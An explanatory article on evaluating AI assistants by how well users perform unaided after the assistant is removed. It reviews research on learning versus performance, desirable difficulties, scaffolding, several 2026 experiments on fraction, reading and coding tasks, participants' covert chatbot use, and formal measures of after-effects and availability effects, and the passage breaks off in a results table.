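# Evaluating AI assistants by users' unaided performance after assistance ends

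## What it means to test users after the assistant is gone

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a language model, that answers questions and does parts of a task on request. Developers and researchers mostly judge assistants by how well people perform while using them. A smaller line of research measures how well the same people later perform comparable tasks without the assistant.

People who perform better with an assistant can perform worse once it is gone. In a hypothetical example, a company trains 100 new clerks to find errors in invoices. Fifty practise on 20 invoices with an AI assistant and get 18 right on average. The other fifty practise on the same invoices alone and get 12 right. A week later, all the clerks check ten new invoices without the assistant. Those who practised alone get seven right, and those who practised with the assistant get five.

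The 18 out of 20 measures assisted performance, which is how well a person does a task while the assistant is available. The scores a week later measure unaided performance, which is how well a person does a comparable task with no AI assistant, under stated rules about other resources such as textbooks or web search.

If the company had looked only at the practice session, it would have concluded that the assistant worked. Accuracy went up, and the clerks probably finished sooner and may well have rated the tool highly. Evaluators usually measure an assistant by task success, speed and user ratings, and they normally collect all three while users still have the assistant. But the clerks could score 18 out of 20 with the assistant's help whether it taught them a great deal or nothing.

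Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, finds that evaluations of AI fact-checking tools do not establish how a person will judge a new claim next month without the tool. Some evaluators test the system alone against a benchmark. Others test whether a correction changes people's belief in the corrected claim, or whether a person and an AI together reach better verdicts than either does alone.

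Many education researchers have not avoided this problem, even though they set out to measure learning. In *The Wrong Test*, Cardoso-Silva (2026) cites a count from a meta-analysis (a pooled statistical analysis) of experiments with ChatGPT. Of the 51 studies behind its estimate of academic performance, nine let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, 33 did not report whether they did, and only nine clearly prohibited it. In the 42 studies that did not clearly prohibit it, a higher score may partly reflect the quality of ChatGPT's output.

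### Performance during practice and learning that lasts

Psychologists distinguished performance from learning decades before chatbots. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as the temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge measurable during or just after practice, and learning as the relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer.

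Retention is how much of a skill or piece of knowledge someone can still use after a delay, which Pan and Bjork (2020) think of as weeks, months or years. Transfer is using what one has learned on problems that differ from the ones practised. A clerk who learned to check invoices has retained the skill if they can still do it three months later, and has transferred it if they can also spot errors in expense claims.

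Nobody can observe learning directly. A teacher has to infer it, as Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, point out, and scores during practice can be a very unreliable basis for the inference. (The vocabulary is a little awkward here. A score on a later test is also a "performance" in the everyday sense, but psychologists treat it as evidence of learning.)

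The closest older parallel to the clerks is research on physical guidance. In a 1968 experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, people practised tracking a moving target with a joystick, while another person physically guided some of them. The guided group did better during training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched. In a later study, guidance from a harness improved cricket bowlers' technique in the short term but brought no lasting benefit over training without it.

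Results from target tracking alone would be weak grounds for worrying about AI assistants, because the task is so unlike checking invoices or writing code, but similar reversals turn up in intellectual tasks. Rohrer and Taylor (2007), in *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning*, had students learn to calculate the volumes of several unfamiliar solids. One group finished all the problems on one solid before starting the next, while another group did the same problems in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but on a test of new problems a week later it solved only 20 percent, while the mixed group solved 63 percent. A plausible reason is that students halfway through a block already know which formula the next problem needs because of how the worksheet is arranged, and they don't have that help on the test.

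Practice scores can also understate learning. In a 1930 experiment, rats that explored a maze for ten days with no food at the end made as many errors as rats that never got food. When the experimenters added food on the eleventh day, the rats' errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had found food there from the start. They had already been learning the maze, though their behaviour had not shown it. So a low practice score, like the lone clerks' 12 out of 20, does not mean that someone is learning little.

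How long researchers wait before testing can change which method looks better. In a 1978 memory experiment, people who had studied the material repeatedly recalled 50 percent of it after five minutes, while people who had taken repeated recall tests recalled 28 percent. Two days later, the first group recalled 23 percent and the second 25 percent. The final difference is slight, but restudying had lost its large early advantage, and a researcher who tested only at five minutes would have recommended the wrong method to anyone who needed the material later in the week.

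Asking learners how much they have learned does not solve the problem, because they can misjudge it. British postal workers who spread their typing practice over more days retained the skill better than colleagues who crammed, yet they were less satisfied with their training because they felt they were falling behind. In another experiment, people learned to recognise painters' styles, either one painter at a time or with the painters mixed together. Mixing worked better for most of them, but even after taking the test, most said that seeing one painter at a time had taught them more. If learners misjudge these training methods so badly, a user's rating of an AI assistant is poor evidence of what the user has learned from it.

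### Desirable difficulties

Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow people down or cause more errors during practice but improve later retention and transfer. Examples include spacing out study sessions, mixing problem types, varying the conditions of practice, and self-testing instead of rereading.

Bjork and Bjork explain these effects with two quantities. Retrieval strength is how easily a person can recall something now, given recent exposure and the cues around them. Storage strength is how firmly it is connected to the rest of what they know. Current performance depends entirely on retrieval strength, while storage strength slows forgetting and speeds relearning. The theory's central assumption is that practice adds less storage strength when retrieval strength is already high. Someone who has just read a solution gains little from reproducing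 it, because it is still easy to recall. Someone who has half forgotten the method and has to reconstruct it will make more mistakes but gain more if they succeed.

A related finding, the generation effect, bears more directly on assistants. People remember a word better if they produce it from a cue, such as "hot" and a blank, than if they read the completed pair. Even wrong guesses can help. When experimenters asked people to guess the partner of "whale" before showing them that it was "mammal", nearly everyone guessed wrong, but they still remembered the pair better than people who had only read it. Memory research therefore predicts that the risk to learning comes early in using an assistant, when the user sees the answer before trying anything. Whether this holds for AI assistants will depend on how people use them.

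Difficulty is not good in itself. Bjork and Bjork stress that many difficulties are undesirable, and that even the useful ones stop being useful when learners lack the background to overcome them. Being slow, vague or obstructive does not make an assistant a better teacher.

### Scaffolding and the assistance dilemma

Human tutors have always had to decide when to stop helping. The standard term for their temporary help is scaffolding, which David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced in 1976 in an article about an adult helping a child build a wooden pyramid puzzle. The adult helps the child do something the child could not do alone, keeps checking what the child can now manage, and adjusts the help to fit. *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (Van de Pol et al., 2010) identifies three characteristics of scaffolding in the later literature: contingency (the help fits the learner's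 current understanding), fading (the help decreases over time) and a transfer of responsibility to the learner.

In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, Pea (2004) treats fading as essential. Support that never fades may be very useful, but Pea classes it as a scaffold for performance, which people must keep using to perform at that level. Commenting on four articles about science-learning software, Pea noted that none referred to evidence on fading or transfer, and asked what was known about students' unaided performance. One program, for example, made students label their notes on animal videos as observations or interpretations. A test of unaided performance would check whether they still made that distinction after the program was closed. Without such a test, Pea argued, the students might resemble Clever Hans, the horse that seemed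 to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintended cues.

The amount of help matters as well as when it ends. A learner who gets too little stays stuck, while a tutor who gives too much does the work the learner would have learned from. Researchers who build computer tutors call this the assistance dilemma, and they regard the right balance as an open problem. In an early study of the puzzle task, which VanLehn and colleagues (2007) summarise, children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to take the next step. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the whole assembly and then asking the child to repeat it, which the experimenters called "disastrous".

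Practice scores are little use for deciding how much help an assistant should give, because more help usually raises them. A designer who tunes an assistant only on assisted performance will therefore tend to make it give complete answers. To find out whether this makes users do worse on their own, someone has to test them again without the help.

### When a tool is meant to stay

Plenty of help is not meant to be phased out. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gives everyday examples, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Handing a calculation or a first draft to an AI assistant also fits this definition.

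Offloading is often sensible. Pea observes that nobody expects people to learn to fly without a plane, or asks scientists to give up their statistical software. Pea suggests that for such tools, people have to weigh the risk of losing the support against the effort of learning to do without it. The clerks' five out of ten is a much bigger problem if they will sometimes have to check invoices alone than if they never will.

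Offloading is also different from dependence, which can mean being either unable or unwilling to do a task without the assistant. A clerk who has the assistant check every invoice but could check them well alone is offloading the work without being dependent in the first sense.

### The phases of a study

Researchers build studies of unaided performance from a small set of phases. Few research questions require all of them, but each phase lets researchers learn something they can't learn from the others.

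- In a baseline test, participants work unaided before the practice begins, which shows what they could already do and whether the groups started level.
- In the assisted phase, one group works with the assistant while another does the comparator activity, such as practising alone or not practising, and the researchers learn how much the assistant helps at the time and how people use it.
- At removal, the researchers withdraw the assistant, with or without warning, and can begin to observe persistence, meaning whether people keep working at a problem instead of skipping it.
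- An immediate test, or assistance-removed test, gives everyone the same unaided tasks straight after the assisted work and shows what they can do at that point, including any passing effects of tiredness or surprise.
- A delayed posttest repeats the unaided test days, weeks or months after the last assisted session and shows retention, or transfer if the problems are of a different kind.
- In a long follow-up, researchers track people over months or years of use, which can show whether they lose skills they had (deskilling) or fail to acquire new ones because the assistant did the work (never-skilling).

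One experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) used the first four phases. Participants solved three easy fraction problems, then worked through 11 more with or without an assistant. The assistant was then removed without warning, and all participants attempted the same three final problems. The session took about 15 minutes, so the design can measure immediate unaided performance but not retention.

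Researchers can use these phases to estimate an after-effect and an availability effect. The after-effect is the difference in later unaided performance that comes from having used the assistant instead of doing the comparator activity. The availability effect is the difference that having the assistant now makes to performance among people with the same history of use.

Trattner argues that unaided tests must use new items, since participants may otherwise remember the earlier answers, and that researchers must say which other resources participants may use. A clerk with the company handbook and a search engine and a clerk with only a pencil are both working without AI, but the two tests measure different abilities.

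Cardoso-Silva also raises an older objection to testing people alone, taken from the learning researchers John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz. They asked fifth graders and college students to draw up recovery plans for bald eagles, and neither group produced an adequate one. A conventional test would have failed both groups. But when the researchers asked what they would need to find out, the fifth graders asked things like how big the eagles were, while the college students asked about ecosystems, past threats and which specialists to consult. The college students' education had prepared them to learn what they did not yet know. A test that scores only finished answers misses that kind of benefit, whether it came from a teacher or an AI assistant. To measure it, researchers can give participants something unfamiliar to learn, with books and time to revise but no AI, and see how much they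 learn.

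## Tests given as soon as the assistant is removed

The quickest way to measure unaided performance is to remove the assistant and keep testing in the same session, so researchers don't have to find the same people again weeks later. Liu and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind, with 1,222 participants in total, and presented the work at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. Some numbers differ slightly between versions of the paper, and the sixth, from October 2026, is the one to use.

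In all three experiments, one group had a chat assistant in a sidebar. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, and the researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so anyone who asked for the answer got it at once. The opening instructions had mentioned that ChatGPT, as they called the assistant, would be missing for some problems, but participants got no warning when the sidebar disappeared after the practice problems. Three test problems followed.

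### Two experiments with fractions

For the first experiment, Liu and colleagues recruited 354 people, of whom 191 got the assistant and 163 worked alone. Both groups did the same 12 problems, which began with sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 and built up to expressions with three operations. Participants could skip any problem. Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* (2026) reports that there was no penalty for a wrong answer. After a wrong answer, participants saw the right one.

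While they had the assistant, its users solved more problems and skipped fewer than the other group. On the three test problems given after it was removed, they solved fewer and skipped more, with a Cohen's d of −0.45 for the solve rate. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. If scores followed a bell curve, a d of −0.45 would mean that the average person in the assistant group did better than only about a third of the other group.

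Two faults in the design make that number hard to trust. The more serious one is that the researchers excluded people based on their scores on the practice problems, when only one group had ChatGPT. This removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 with the assistant, since someone who can't multiply fractions can still copy a correct answer from a sidebar. The weaker people therefore stayed in the assistant group, and their scores counted toward its test results.

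A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each group has 100 people, of whom 75 solve 80 percent of test problems alone and 25 solve 20 percent, and the assistant has no after-effect. Both groups would average 65 percent. If the control group loses its 25 weaker people and the assistant group loses no one, the control group's average rises to 80 percent. The assistant group then scores 15 points lower, even though the assistant did not affect anyone's unaided performance.

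The other fault was that only the assistant group had something taken away. Their screen changed just before the test, while the control group carried on as before, so the interruption could have caused some of the difference between the groups.

Liu and colleagues fixed both faults in the second experiment. All 667 participants first did three one-step problems without help, and the researchers excluded people based on that pretest, so the same rule applied to everyone. They excluded 41 people from each group, leaving 308 of the 349 with the assistant and 277 of the 318 without. The control group also had a sidebar during the 11 practice problems and lost it before the test. The sidebar held worked solutions to the pretest problems, which both groups had already seen, so it gave the control group no new information.

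After these corrections, the effect on the solve rate shrank from −0.45 to −0.20, which is small by the usual rule of thumb but, with 585 people, unlikely to be due to chance. The assistant group still skipped slightly more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The researchers then applied a stricter filter, keeping only people who had solved all three pretest problems, roughly 140 in each group. (The counts in the paper's appendix are inconsistent by a few people.) In this sample the control group solved 85 percent of the test problems and the assistant group 78 percent, so the assistant group missed about one extra problem for every five people. The skip rates were 5 and 7 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce.

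The faults of the first experiment may not account for the whole difference between −0.45 and −0.20. Estimates from samples of this size vary by chance, and the second experiment also changed the instructions. In the first, the researchers asked people to try to use the AI. In the second, they told people to use it however they liked, and they strongly encouraged the control group, but not the assistant group, to use pen and paper and take their time. That could matter a good deal for a problem like (3/4 − 1/2) × (2/3 + 1/4), which is awkward to do in one's head. The control group may have been more likely to have a pencil in hand when the sidebar disappeared. The second experiment is clearly the better of the two, but even its small effect may be partly due to the instructions.

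### The same test with reading comprehension

The third experiment replaced fractions with questions in the style of the SAT, the American university entrance test. Each question gave two short texts that took positions on a topic, such as whether esports are sports, and usually asked how the second text's author would respond to the first. Liu and colleagues recruited 201 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They gave 104 people the assistant and 97 a panel of general reading tips. Everyone answered one pretest question alone, then five practice questions with the assistant or the tips, then three test questions without either.

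The researchers compared 85 assistant users with 83 controls, after excluding 33 people who failed an attention check or got the pretest question wrong. The assistant users solved 76 percent of the test questions, compared with 89 percent for the controls (d = −0.42). The assistant users also skipped more questions, 8 percent against 1 percent (d = 0.42). The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time.

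| Experiment | Task | Recruited (assistant / control) | Analysed (assistant / control) | Effect on solve rate | Effect on skip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fractions | 191 / 163 | 185 / 120 | d = −0.45 | Higher with assistant |
| 2 | Fractions, faults repaired | 349 / 318 | 308 / 277 | d = −0.20 | Not significant |
| 3 | Reading | 104 / 97 | 85 / 83 | d = −0.42 | d = 0.42 |

The effect in the reading experiment looks twice as large as in the second fraction experiment, but the sample was much smaller. The effect's 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.73 to −0.11, which includes the second fraction experiment's −0.20. The pretest was also weaker, because it had a single question with four options, so a person who guessed would pass a quarter of the time. As a check, the researchers dropped the two lowest scorers from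 the assistant group to make the groups the same size, and the assistant group still scored lower, at 78 percent against 89 percent.

### Developers learning an unfamiliar library

The participants in the fraction experiments already knew something about fractions. A randomized trial at the AI company Anthropic tested people on material that was new to them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited software developers who had used Python, a programming language, for more than a year but had never used Trio, one of its libraries. (A library is a package of ready-made code. Trio helps a program do several things at once.)

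The final sample was 52 people, 26 in each group. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Both groups had instructions, examples and web search, and one group also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution if asked. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, worth 27 points, which tested whether they understood the concepts behind Trio, could tell what a piece of code does, and could find errors.

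According to Anthropic's summary, the assistant group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the control group 67 percent. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect is large either way (d = 0.74), and it hardly changed when Shen and Tamkin adjusted for how fast people had finished a warm-up task. The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors.

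The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. That probably understates how much time it could save, because four people in the control group ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with the assistant finished. The software engineer Goedecke gives another reason in *How does AI impact skill formation?* Many of the assistant users typed out its code by hand instead of pasting it. Goedecke calculates that without those people, the assistant group was 25 percent faster. The people who retyped the code scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it.

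Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
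| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 percent, slightly above the control group. These groups are tiny, and the people in them chose how to use the assistant, so the result doesn't establish that the assistant does no harm when people use it to understand what they are doing. Developers who stop to ask why the code works might have done well on the quiz anyway. Anthropic makes no causal claim about the patterns.

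### Why people do worse without the assistant

A lower score just after removal could mean that people have lost a skill, have had less practice, are less willing to try, or are unsettled for a few minutes by losing the assistant. Losing a skill after a quarter of an hour of assistance would be alarming, while a few minutes of annoyance would hardly matter.

Lost skill is the least plausible explanation. None of Shen and Tamkin's participants had used Trio before, so they had no skill with it to lose and could at most have failed to acquire one. In the fraction experiments, it is hard to believe that adults forgot how to add fractions in 15 minutes, and the design could not have shown it if they had. Liu and colleagues report that people who asked the assistant for direct answers did worse on the test than on their pretest. But the pretest problems all needed one step, such as 1/2 ÷ 1/4,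 while two of the three test problems needed two or three. Someone who can solve only one-step problems would score lower on the test without having forgotten anything.

The exclusions add to this problem. If researchers keep people because they did well on a short test, some of those people were lucky and will tend to do worse next time, whatever happens in between. To measure loss, researchers would need two equally difficult sets of problems, one before and one after, and evidence that the assistant group's scores fell more than the control group's.

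Less practice explains more of the evidence. While the control group worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems, people in the assistant group could get through them without doing any fractions. Some of the practice material then reappeared on the test. The first test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also been a practice problem, and the second test problem included the sum 2/3 + 1/4, which had appeared in two of the practice problems. A person who had worked out that sum by hand ten minutes earlier had a head start on two thirds of the test. Using new items, as Trattner advises, would have prevented this.

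The reading test has a milder version of the same problem. Its first two questions follow the same template: one text describes short-term costs, and a second argues that they fade over the years. The correct option is nearly the same in both questions. The practice questions also followed templates, so people who had worked through five of them alone probably had a better sense of what makes the wrong options wrong.

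In the developers' trial, the median developer in the control group ran into three errors while coding, and the median assistant user ran into one. Some errors came from misusing Trio, such as forgetting to wait for a function that runs in the background, and the quiz covered those ideas. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the control group did better on the quiz because they had to sort out such errors themselves. This explanation fits the large gap on the error-finding questions, but the researchers did not vary the number of errors people met, so it is plausible but untested.

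If missing practice is the explanation, how much people learn outside the laboratory depends on how much practice they get in total. Goedecke argues that someone who learns less from each task might still learn more overall by getting through more tasks. That is possible in principle, but in this trial both groups did the same two tasks and the assistant users finished only slightly sooner, so they had little spare time to catch up.

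Liu and colleagues put more weight on motivation. They suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to expect tasks to take seconds, so unaided work feels like more effort than before. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of, and so give up sooner. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments measured skipping and did not test either explanation.

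Skipping is a rough measure of persistence. A person who stares at a problem for two minutes and then skips it has persisted more than someone who types a random fraction, but would be recorded as less persistent. Liu and colleagues also counted a skipped problem as a wrong answer, so a group that skips more will have a lower solve rate even if its members are just as able.

Counting only the problems people attempted gives a rough sense of how much skipping matters. In the reading experiment, the assistant group solved about 83 percent of these and the control group about 90 percent. The gap falls from 13 points to 7, so skipping could account for up to half of it. It may account for less, since people probably skip questions they would have got wrong. In the stricter analysis of the second fraction experiment, the same calculation gives 84 and 89 percent, and the gap hardly changes. Lower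 persistence may therefore explain much of the gap in reading, but most of the gap in fractions comes from problems that people tried and got wrong.

The remaining explanation is that removal itself upsets people. flyingpenguin's *Skinner's AI*, a blog post on the experiments, interprets the whole result as a withdrawal effect, in which people who had become used to a reward responded less when it stopped. This is close to the researchers' own idea about expectations. Three problems given straight after removal can't show whether the effect wears off by the tenth problem or lasts into the next day.

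Giving the control group a sidebar and then removing it was sensible, but it matched only the change on the screen. Losing a panel of worked examples one has already seen is very different from losing a tool that answers everything. The developers' trial is less open to this objection because the researchers had told participants that a quiz would follow, and the quiz was a different activity from the coding rather than more coding without help. The assistant group still scored much lower, so missed practice looks like the main cause when people are learning something new. The small effect on fractions could come from missed practice, low motivation or the disruption of removal, and nobody can yet separate these causes.

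These experiments also don't show that the declines are unique to AI. Liu acknowledged to Live Science that calculators might cause similar declines, and said the reason for studying AI was that people can use it to offload reasoning in so many areas.

### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

In the second fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues also compared people by how they had used the assistant. Those who asked it for answers did worse on the test than everyone else, including those who used it for hints. Liu told Live Science the most significant finding was that people who offload more become less persistent.

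The link between asking for answers and doing worse alone is also the finding with the weakest support. The researchers randomly assigned people to have the assistant or not, but those who had it chose whether to ask for answers. People who were tired, in a hurry or shaky on fractions had more reason to ask, and they would also have done worse on a test without the assistant. The paper says that the relationship is not necessarily causal.

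Researchers often deal with this by comparing people who started at the same level, but the pretest here is not much help for that. The problems were so easy that people who find fractions effortless and people who can only just manage them could both get full marks, and the exclusions had already removed many of those who did badly. The pretest also could not show whether someone was in a hurry to finish.

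To find out whether hints are better than answers, researchers have to assign them at random. Kubilay and Mumcu (2026), in *AI Assistance and Student Problem Solving*, registered a trial that does something close to this with about 2,500 students aged 16 to 18. Some can request an AI-written solution from the start, some only after a delay, and a control group gets no help. Within the two AI groups, half receive a correct solution and half an incorrect one. All students then attempt a second problem alone. Comparing immediate with delayed help will show whether having time to try the problem first matters, as research on generating answers would predict. With 500 students in each group, the trial can reliably detect a difference of about nine percentage points. That might not be enough, since the gap in the stricter fraction analysis was only seven.

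### Tests that pay nothing for a right answer

Kubilay and Mumcu will also reward results in both stages, whereas Liu and colleagues told participants, under the word "Important", that payment did not depend on how many problems they answered correctly. Participants earned about 15 dollars an hour whether they solved the last three problems or skipped them all.

Flat pay is common. It removes one reason to cheat, and it lets researchers see what people do when nothing forces them to try, as is the case for much unaided work in ordinary life. But it makes scores a poor measure of ability. A low score could mean that somebody couldn't solve the problem or that they saw no reason to bother, and these may not be equally common in the two groups. People who have just watched ChatGPT do fractions for ten minutes may see particularly little point in doing them by hand for no extra money. If so,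 the test makes the assistant look more harmful to people's abilities than it is. Researchers could check this by paying half of each group for correct answers. If the gap disappeared among those paid this way, it was due to willingness rather than ability.

Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat 150 dollars and told them to work as fast as possible. This gave assistant users a strong incentive to accept the code and continue without studying it, and several regretted doing so. One said they had become "lazy" about reading the introduction to Trio, and another wished for more time with the assistant's explanations. Developers who needed Trio for their jobs might have taken that time. But much real work also has a deadline and no reward for learning, so the instructions may not be so unrealistic.

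### Secret use of AI during the test

People who take an unaided test at home may use AI even when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, with 39 people, 35 percent of the no-AI group used it anyway. They gave stricter warnings in a second pilot, with 107 people, but about 25 percent of the no-AI group still used it. People used AI for the quiz as well as the coding. Shen and Tamkin then switched to a different recruitment platform and had participants record their screens. The recordings showed that the control group had followed the rules.

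Cheating seems much less common on Prolific, the site that Liu and colleagues used. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to the studies they had completed on the site. About 68 percent had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1 percent of their 712,930 submissions. Five percent of the workers produced 64 percent of the assisted submissions.

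That average covers every sort of study, including opinion surveys where participants gain little from asking a chatbot. It also leaves out other AI services, which most of these people used too. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) recorded keystrokes in three Prolific studies with 928 participants. They found that about 9 percent had submitted text they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. Those people outscored the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

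Cheating can bias the comparison in either direction, depending on who cheats and when. If people in both groups cheat equally on the test, their inflated scores make the difference between the groups look smaller. Asher and colleagues estimate that the cheating they found could shrink a measured effect by 10 percent. If people in the control group use a chatbot during practice, they get the treatment they were meant to go without, which also makes the effect look smaller than it is. But a control participant who has had ChatGPT open in another tab all along can keep using it on the test, while an assistant user who never needed another tab loses the sidebar and has no AI help. The control group's scores would then be too high, and the assistant would seem to do harm.

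Secret AI use in the control group probably did not create the effect in the fraction results, though it could have noticeably changed the size of an effect this small. In the stricter analysis, the control group solved 85 percent of the problems and the assistant group 78 percent. Suppose the assistant had no after-effect and only control participants cheated, getting everything right. If the cheaters were of average ability, nearly a third of the control group would have had to cheat to produce that gap. If they would otherwise have solved half the problems, one in seven would have been enough. Shen and Tamkin saw rates like these in their pilots, but Sehgal and colleagues and Asher and colleagues found much lower rates on Prolific.

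The fraction experiments took few precautions against AI use. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use other AI tools and required answers as fractions to discourage calculators, but this format does not prevent chatbot use. Short answers are also easy to copy and hard to check. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector does not check. In 40 percent of assisted submissions, the worker had consulted ChatGPT only once, but on a three-problem test a single question can determine a third of the score. Workers also risked little by using AI, since they were paid in all 60 reviewed cases where the instructions clearly banned it.

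A study of an online mathematics program suggests that unsupervised scores can be misleading over a longer period. FutureEd reports that after the release of ChatGPT, students did worse on word problems in supervised exams but better when unsupervised. Someone with only the unsupervised scores would have thought the students were improving.

A bonus for correct answers makes people try harder, but it also gives them more reason to cheat. Sehgal and colleagues found AI use more often in better-paid studies, though they did not look specifically at bonuses for correct answers. Researchers can offer the bonus safely if they record screens or test people in a supervised room. Both cost more per person, however, and an effect as small as the one in the second fraction experiment takes several hundred people to detect.

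## Choosing the comparison

The clerks who practised with the assistant later got five invoices out of ten right on their own. Whether the assistant made them worse depends on the comparison. They did worse than the clerks who practised alone, who got seven. But if a third group had spent the training day filing and got four right a week later, practising with the assistant would have been better than not practising. If the assistant users would have got only three right before the training, they have improved. If they would get nine right today with the assistant, they do worse without it, just as nearly everyone does worse at arithmetic without a calculator.

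All of this can be true of the same fifty people, but researchers need different data to establish each part. Published studies often leave the comparison unclear. In *ChatGPT in education*, Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can yet confidently attribute the gains in this literature to ChatGPT, partly because the control groups are mismatched or poorly described.

### The after-effect and the availability effect

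Trattner, who studies people who check claims with AI tools, defines a separate quantity for each comparison. The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) is the after-effect, and the Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) is the availability effect.

To estimate the after-effect, researchers vary what people did in the past and later give everyone the same kind of test without AI:

> ETE(c, k; τ, d, b, q) = E[ Y(c, q; τ, b) − Y(k, q; τ, b) ]

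Y is 1 if a person gets a new item right and 0 if they don't, and E is the average over people and items. The letter c stands for the practice being evaluated, such as checking ten claims with the assistant, and k for the comparator, such as checking ten claims alone. The remaining letters are conditions researchers must fix for both groups: the delay before the test (τ), how far the new items differ from the practised ones (d), which resources other than AI people may use (b), and the rules for any other tests along the way (q).

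In principle, each person has one value of Y, their later unaided performance, if they practise with the assistant and another if they practise without it. A researcher can observe only one of these, because nobody can undo the first kind of practice and start again with the other. Random assignment still lets the researcher estimate the average difference, because the two groups differ only by chance at the start.

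To estimate the availability effect, researchers take people with the same history and vary whether they have the assistant now:

> TRC(c; π, b) = E[ Y(c, H, 1; b) − Y(c, H, 0; b) ]

Here Y is the result on an item soon after practice, and H is everything relevant that the person has done up to that point. A 1 means the assistant is on, a 0 means it is off, and π is the rule the researchers use to switch it.

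The name Tool-Removal Cost is a little misleading, and Trattner keeps it only for continuity. The measure is the difference between users' scores with the tool and without it. A difference of 20 points does not mean that users have lost 20 points of ability or depend on the tool, since even an excellent fact-checker may do better with a good assistant. The difference can also be negative, if the assistant gives bad advice and people follow it. Researchers should report both scores as well as the difference, because a 20-point gap could mean 90 percent with the tool and 70 without, or 70 and 50.

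### The same assistant against two comparators

In a hypothetical example from Trattner, people who practised with AI and people who practised alone both judge 70 percent of new claims correctly some time after practice, while people who did not practise judge 60 percent correctly. Straight after practice, the AI group scores 20 percentage points higher with the assistant than without it.

If students who practised with an AI assistant later score the same unaided as students who practised alone, and 10 points higher than students who did not practise, the after-effect is zero by the first comparison and +10 points by the second. A teacher who wants to replace ordinary exercises with AI-assisted ones should use the first, because it shows that students would perform about as well either way. The comparison with no practice is the right one for a teacher who has a spare hour to fill.

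Trattner calls the result of the comparison with practising alone "verification on loan". Users score an extra 20 points while they have the tool, but afterwards they score the same as people who practised without it. They still score ten points higher than people who did not practise, so it would be wrong to conclude that the assistant taught them nothing.

The choice of comparator matters more if we change the AI group's score on the later test to 65 percent. The after-effect would then be −5 points compared with practising alone and +5 compared with not practising, so a researcher could accurately report either that the assistant harmed learning or that it helped. Now suppose the researcher lets the AI group keep the assistant during that test, and it still adds 20 points. The AI group scores 85 percent and the people who practised alone score 70, so the researcher reports a gain of 15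 points. That gain is the sum of an availability effect of +20 and an after-effect of −5. Studies that let students use ChatGPT during the assessment combine these two effects in the same way.

None of these numbers shows whether anyone has lost a skill, since the example includes no equally hard test from before the practice.

In a full study, Trattner would randomly assign people to four groups. The first would practise with a version of the assistant that gives its verdict at once. The second would use a version that shows the evidence and asks for the user's judgment before revealing the verdict. The third would practise alone, and the fourth would spend the same amount of time on something unrelated. Trattner calls this last condition "no additional practice" because taking the tests is already a little practice.

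If the assistant tells its users the right answer after every claim, but the comparison group practises alone and never finds out how it did, the AI group gets an advantage from feedback that an answer sheet could have provided. Researchers have to give both groups the same feedback or treat the difference in feedback as part of what they are testing.

### Switching the assistant on and off at random

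In Trattner's protocol, everyone takes a baseline test without AI and then does their assigned practice. The people who used AI then complete a short probe in which they judge new claims, and the researchers randomly decide when the assistant is on. After a further delay, for example 7 to 14 days, everyone judges another set of new claims without AI.

An experiment that Trattner describes shows why the switching has to be random. The researchers used health claims and assigned 552 American adults to one of the two AI versions or to practice with sources. In the probe, both AI groups had the assistant for the first four claims but not the last four.

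| Version of the assistant | First four claims, with AI | Last four claims, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Evidence first | 92.1% | 64.3% |

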